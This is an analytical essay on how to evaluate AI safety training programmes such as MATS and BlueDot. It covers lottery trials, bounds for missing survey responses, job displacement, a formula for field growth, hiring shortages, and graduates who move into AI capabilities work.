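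Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a course has no effect and an evaluator tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Fodor and Tidmarsh tested 20 measures and found one significant difference, in donations, which they rightly distrusted. Organisers should publish one main outcome, and the date they will measure it, before they see any results.

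Whoever classifies the careers should not know who took the course. A commenter on the animal advocacy trial recommended a blind rater for its LinkedIn data. Many graduates will list the course on their profiles, so someone else should delete its name before the rater sees the data.

### Missing replies

When some people do not reply, evaluators can calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about them, as with MATS's alumni survey. In a lottery, they have to do this for both the winners and the losers.

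Suppose a course fills its places by lottery, admitting 200 applicants and turning away 200. In a follow-up survey, 150 of those admitted reply, and 30 of them (20%) work in AI safety. Of those turned away, 120 reply, and 12 of them (10%) work in AI safety. The course seems to have raised the rate by 10 percentage points.

In the worst case for the course, none of the 50 missing winners works in AI safety and all 80 missing losers do. The rates are then 15% for winners (30 ÷ 200) and 46% for losers (92 ÷ 200). In the best case, all the missing winners work in the field and none of the missing losers does, which gives 40% and 6%. The true difference in this sample could therefore be anything from −31 to +34 percentage points.

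Searching public records can narrow this range dramatically. Suppose the evaluator traces all but ten people in each group:

| | Winners in AI safety | Losers in AI safety | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among those traced | 34 of 190 | 16 of 190 | +9.5 |
| Worst case | 34 of 200 | 26 of 200 | +4 |
| Best case | 44 of 200 | 16 of 200 | +14 |

Even the worst case now favours the course. But these bounds account only for missing people, and chance adds a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

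If tracing people is impossible, Lee bounds give a narrower range than the extreme cases. The method assumes that winning a place made some people more likely to reply and nobody less likely. In the original example, 30 more winners than losers replied, so the evaluator removes 30 winners to make the groups comparable. If all 30 worked in AI safety, none of the remaining 120 did, and the difference is −10 percentage points. If none of the 30 did, 30 of the remaining 120 did (25%), and the difference is +15 points. The range still includes both a decrease and an increase, which is a good reason to spend money on finding people instead of on more elaborate statistics.

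### Objections to these tests

Lotteries can be fair, although some people disagree. When 200 good candidates apply for 100 places, half will miss out under any system, and admission scores are too unreliable to rank similar candidates precisely. Organisers could admit the clearly outstanding applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones and draw lots for the rest, provided that they explain this in advance. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest something similar for conferences, with about 60 borderline applicants. That would allocate places fairly, but the trial would be far too small, because with 30 people per group, the chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% is less than one in five.

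The objection is stronger for a large online course, where an extra participant costs almost nothing. Animal Advocacy Careers excluded half of the applicants to its service only to measure the service's effect, and wrote in its 2020 review that it would not do so again if it repeated the service. In such cases, a waiting list is easier to justify than exclusion. Organisers could also randomly assign people to two versions of the course, which would show which version works better but not whether either is better than no course.

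A second objection is that a few exceptional people do most of the good. One organiser who commented on the audit said that ML4Good runs its bootcamps mainly for the best three of about 15 participants. A discontinuity design cannot measure the effect on them, because it compares only applicants near the admission cutoff. The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and an excellent candidate could benefit more than others from a good mentor.

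A lottery that included the strongest applicants could in principle test whether a course produces more exceptional careers, but exceptional success is so rare that detecting even a doubling from 0.5% to 1% would take more than 9,000 people. This problem also affects introductory courses, although their organisers have less idea in advance who the exceptional people will be. Organisers can at least report the most successful careers in both groups alongside the averages.

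Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that results would arrive too late, since a programme's most important achievements often take 6 to 18 months to appear and very powerful AI may be only a few years away. This is a good argument against postponing a programme until a trial is finished, but a study of past applicants would not delay anything. People who applied to BlueDot in 2022 have already had four years to change careers. The argument also counts against introductory teaching, because beginners would have little time to retrain if waiting 18 months for evidence is too long.

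Kidd also objects that MATS mentors are volunteers who choose which fellows they work with, and might leave if the programme assigned fellows to them at random. This is a serious obstacle to random assignment in a fellowship, although a mentor who cannot decide between two applicants might agree to toss a coin. It hardly affects a large introductory course, where facilitators usually teach whoever is in their group.

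## When changed careers make the field grow

A lottery for course places could show that the course moved people into AI safety, but not that the field had grown. If a former student gets a research post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, which economists call displacement, the same amount of safety research gets done.

### Displacement

The best test of displacement comes from a programme of intensive job counselling for young French graduates without stable work. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomised offers of counselling in two stages. They first randomly set the share of job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets who would get an offer, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. This let them compare people who got no offer in places where others did with similar people in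 places where nobody did.

J-PAL's *Job placement and displacement* reports that after eight months, job seekers offered a job placement programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than others in the same area. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas without the programme, so the net gain was only about 0.4 points. In the most competitive job markets, those not offered it were 7.7 points behind. The 2.5-point advantage had disappeared by twelve months.

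In an ordinary lottery, which compares winners and losers in the same place, the programme's effect would have appeared to be the full 2.5 points. A trial of an AI safety course could overstate its effect in the same way if winners took jobs that losers would otherwise have had. However, the counselling mostly helped people compete for existing jobs, while a course can also teach skills that employers cannot find.

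Displacement also happens in research. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 30% of them to the United States. According to NBER's summary, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Americans in the same specialities published far less than expected, and some moved to weaker institutions. The newcomers largely filled the gap, but the total output of American institutions did not rise substantially, because the number of research jobs was relatively fixed.

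*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. But if funders' budgets determine how many jobs exist, one more trained applicant may change only who gets hired.

How much an employer loses by missing a particular applicant depends on how much applicants differ. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, simulates this. If ability varies like height, the best two people in a large pool are only about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If it varies more like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the gap between the best two widens as more people apply, so the best applicant for a very popular job could be hard to replace. But an employer hiring ten people would lose much less by missing the tenth, since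 in the income-like case the gap between the tenth and eleventh is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The model's author is unsure which pattern fits real jobs.

The person who misses out may do other useful work, including in another AI safety job. Taking that job could displace someone else, who might displace a third person. The field gains a worker only if the last person in this chain fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

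### Calculating growth

The extra work a course produces, in person-years, is roughly:

growth = (*N* × *r* × *w* × *T*) + (*N* × *a* × *w* × *m*)

Of the *N* participants, the course redirects a share *r* into the field, where they stay for *T* years. It accelerates a share *a*, who enter *m* years earlier than they otherwise would have. For both groups, *w* is the share of their work that nobody else would have done. Accelerated people are included because someone else might have held the post until they arrived.

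In the two invented cases below, 1,000 people take a course and 100 of them later work in AI safety:

| | Hopeful case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected | 40 | 5 |
| Accelerated | 60, by a year | 40, by three months |
| Would have entered at the same time anyway | 0 | 55 |
| Share of work nobody else would have done | 80% | 20% |
| Years a redirected person stays | 5 | 5 |
| Person-years from redirection | 40 × 0.8 × 5 = 160 | 5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5 |
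| Person-years from acceleration | 60 × 0.8 × 1 = 48 | 40 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2 |
| Total | 208 | 7 |

Organisers could truthfully report a 10% placement rate in both cases, but the course adds 30 times as much work in the hopeful case as in the doubtful one. If the course cost £440 per student, as BlueDot's did in 2022, an extra year of work would cost about £2,100 in the hopeful case and £63,000 in the doubtful one.

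Changing *w* alone from 80% to 20% would reduce the hopeful total from 208 to 52. Yet none of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published anything about whether employers could have hired someone equally good. Surveys of people in the field do not fill this gap, because respondents cannot know who would have had their jobs instead. They can provide some evidence about *r*. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey in which over 60% of respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path.

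Hiring managers are better placed to judge whether a graduate added to the field or took a job that another candidate would have filled. Soon after hiring a graduate, they could be asked by the programme who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the graduate had not applied. Their answers would still be guesses.

### What the field is short of

Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the published evidence on hiring in spring 2026, considers the supply of young technical researchers strong and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She finds shortages of research managers, experienced operations staff, grantmakers, and senior researchers who can mentor the young ones.

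If the field of 1,100 grew by 40% in a year, about its average pace since 2022, it would gain 440 jobs, or roughly one for every five fellows. This comparison is rough because some people complete two fellowships, others return to a degree, and the count of 1,100 missed some organisations. But even twice as many new jobs would be enough for fewer than half of the fellows.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and came to a similar view. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations with money still hire only people who need little help. Another hundred beginners would not solve this problem, although some might become supervisors after several years.

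Job advertisements fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Explicitly senior titles made up 46% of the jobs, and 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Eight organisations is a small sample, and most of the other titles did not indicate seniority.

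Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers a larger set of advertisements, from three years of the 80,000 Hours job board. Of these, 43% called for research skills and 14% for management, but high demand for research skills does not mean that researchers are scarce. The organisers of a new residency for generalists, such as programme managers, report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer. The organisers had some reason to emphasise the shortage, because they were promoting their programme. Żurek also found that fewer than 9% of leadership postings called for research skills, so training more researchers may be a poor way to produce leaders.

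The best argument that new applicants add to the field is that some jobs stay empty. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews, describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one job, yet reports that posts across the field go unfilled for months. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready to advance, and some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. More applicants will not necessarily fill the posts that employers leave empty out of caution.

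Long vacancies may not be typical either. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for AI evaluation, training and safety work, found that the median job in alignment or interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) stayed open for 41 days. His figures cover only closed jobs, which leaves out some of the hardest to fill, and he cannot always tell whether a job was filled or withdrawn.

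This evidence suggests that *w* is low for a typical junior researcher and higher for an exceptional one or for someone who can already manage people. A course for experienced engineers might therefore add more to the field than an undergraduate course with the same placement rate.

### Founders, employers' time and earlier entry

Graduates can also create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he leads, would not exist without MATS. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that founders multiply the number of people the field can recruit and employ. Mentor applications to MATS were growing by 50% a year and fellow applications even faster, while the number of employed researchers grew by only 25%. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest because he founds and builds such organisations.

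If a former student founds an organisation with ten jobs, the field may gain ten workers, but only if the money would otherwise have gone unspent or been spent outside the field. The founder may also hire senior people away from other safety organisations. One reader of Kidd's essay warned that such multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because it is hard to keep new people working on the right problems instead of easier ones.

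Whether a changed career makes the field grow also depends on the kind of organisation the person joins. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, argues that many recent hires at safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that bring people into the field. But if the main shortage is of supervisors, a new research group with its own supervisors would reduce the number of people waiting for supervision, whereas another programme for beginners would mostly add to it.

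Programmes can help the field even when they add nobody to it, by saving employers time on hiring. At five minutes each, reading 670 applications takes 56 hours, and work tests and interviews take longer. MATS Research found that employers trust a reference from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate more than credentials or publications. A fellowship mentor can provide such a reference after several months. Employers learn much less from a candidate's admission to an introductory course that accepts three-quarters of its applicants, and the course's facilitators see participants for only a few hours a week.

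Earlier entry is already in the formula, but it matters more when less time is left. If work on AI safety will matter for the next 20 years, bringing someone in a year early adds a twentieth as much as redirecting someone for the whole period. If only the next three years matter, it adds a third as much.

### Students who stay in ordinary engineering jobs

Placement rates don't count former students who stay in ordinary jobs and build safer products. In the doubtful case above, 900 of the 1,000 participants never work in AI safety. If 45 of them each spent two hours of a 40-hour week on safety tests they would otherwise have skipped, they would add 2.25 person-years of safety work a year. Over five years that comes to about 11 person-years, more than the 7 from changed careers. Displacement is also less of a problem, because these engineers already have their jobs.

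No good study has tested whether former students do this. The reports from Toronto students who said ethics modules had helped them on work placements are encouraging, but those students were judging their own conduct. An evaluator could ask a few large employers whether teams that include former students test their products more thoroughly than similar teams. Even if they do, the reason may be that engineers who care about safety choose careful teams.

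Some of these engineers may also move into safety later. MATS Research found that the largest AI companies usually choose their own engineers to build safety measures into products, because the work requires years of industry experience and knowledge of the company's systems. Someone who took a course as a student might start such work five years later, long after most evaluations of the course had ended.

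### Graduates who work on capabilities

Some graduates join AI companies to work on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Job titles do not always separate this work from safety work. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni chose "capabilities" as their field, but one of them described the work as "Alignment and pretraining", pretraining being the first stage of training a large model. Training chatbots on human feedback makes them both better behaved and more useful, and people in the field disagree about whether it has been good for safety.

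One defence of programmes that supply both capabilities and safety researchers is that they can improve the ratio between the two. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. That is an improvement if safety researchers mainly need to keep up, but it is less reassuring if 500 more capabilities researchers would bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to control them.

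Organisers can make the disagreement explicit by calculating a break-even point. If a course redirects 80 people into safety and 20 into capabilities, it does more good than harm unless each capabilities researcher does at least four times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Readers can then apply their own estimate of that ratio. Displacement applies to the harm too, since a leading AI company could probably have hired someone else. An organiser who ignores displacement when counting the good done by safety researchers should not use it to discount the harm done by capabilities researchers.

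In the discussion of Kidd's essay, one critic argued that expanding the field mostly supplies talent to the leading AI companies, and that safety researchers there are pressured to understate the risks. Kidd replied that he would like more safety researchers at such companies. He knew of only two start-ups selling training data to AI developers that had grown out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Counting organisations is a weak reply, because one influential company could have more effect than many small charities. The count also leaves out graduates hired by existing companies. Programmes should report those graduates separately instead of including them in a single placement rate.

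### AI systems that do research

AI systems now do part of the work that junior researchers used to do. Employers told MATS Research that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions and check what AI systems produce. They said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and leave someone else to rewrite it.

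In late 2025, however, technical organisations still strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an established research plan, even though they expected AI to take over this kind of work. Their forecast may be wrong, and MATS Research had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring had held up. The small number of junior jobs in June 2026 does not confirm the forecast, since a shortage of supervisors would have the same effect. Counting the same organisations' vacancies every six months would at least show whether junior jobs are disappearing.

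Readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* disagreed about what this means for teaching. One expected very advanced AI by 2028 and would already give less priority to the early stages of training. Another replied that able newcomers can use AI to make up for their inexperience, and that people in AI safety achieve most of what they do through work other than research. Both could be right about different students. A beginner who needs three years to become useful may arrive too late, while an experienced engineer may need only to learn which safety problems are worth working on.
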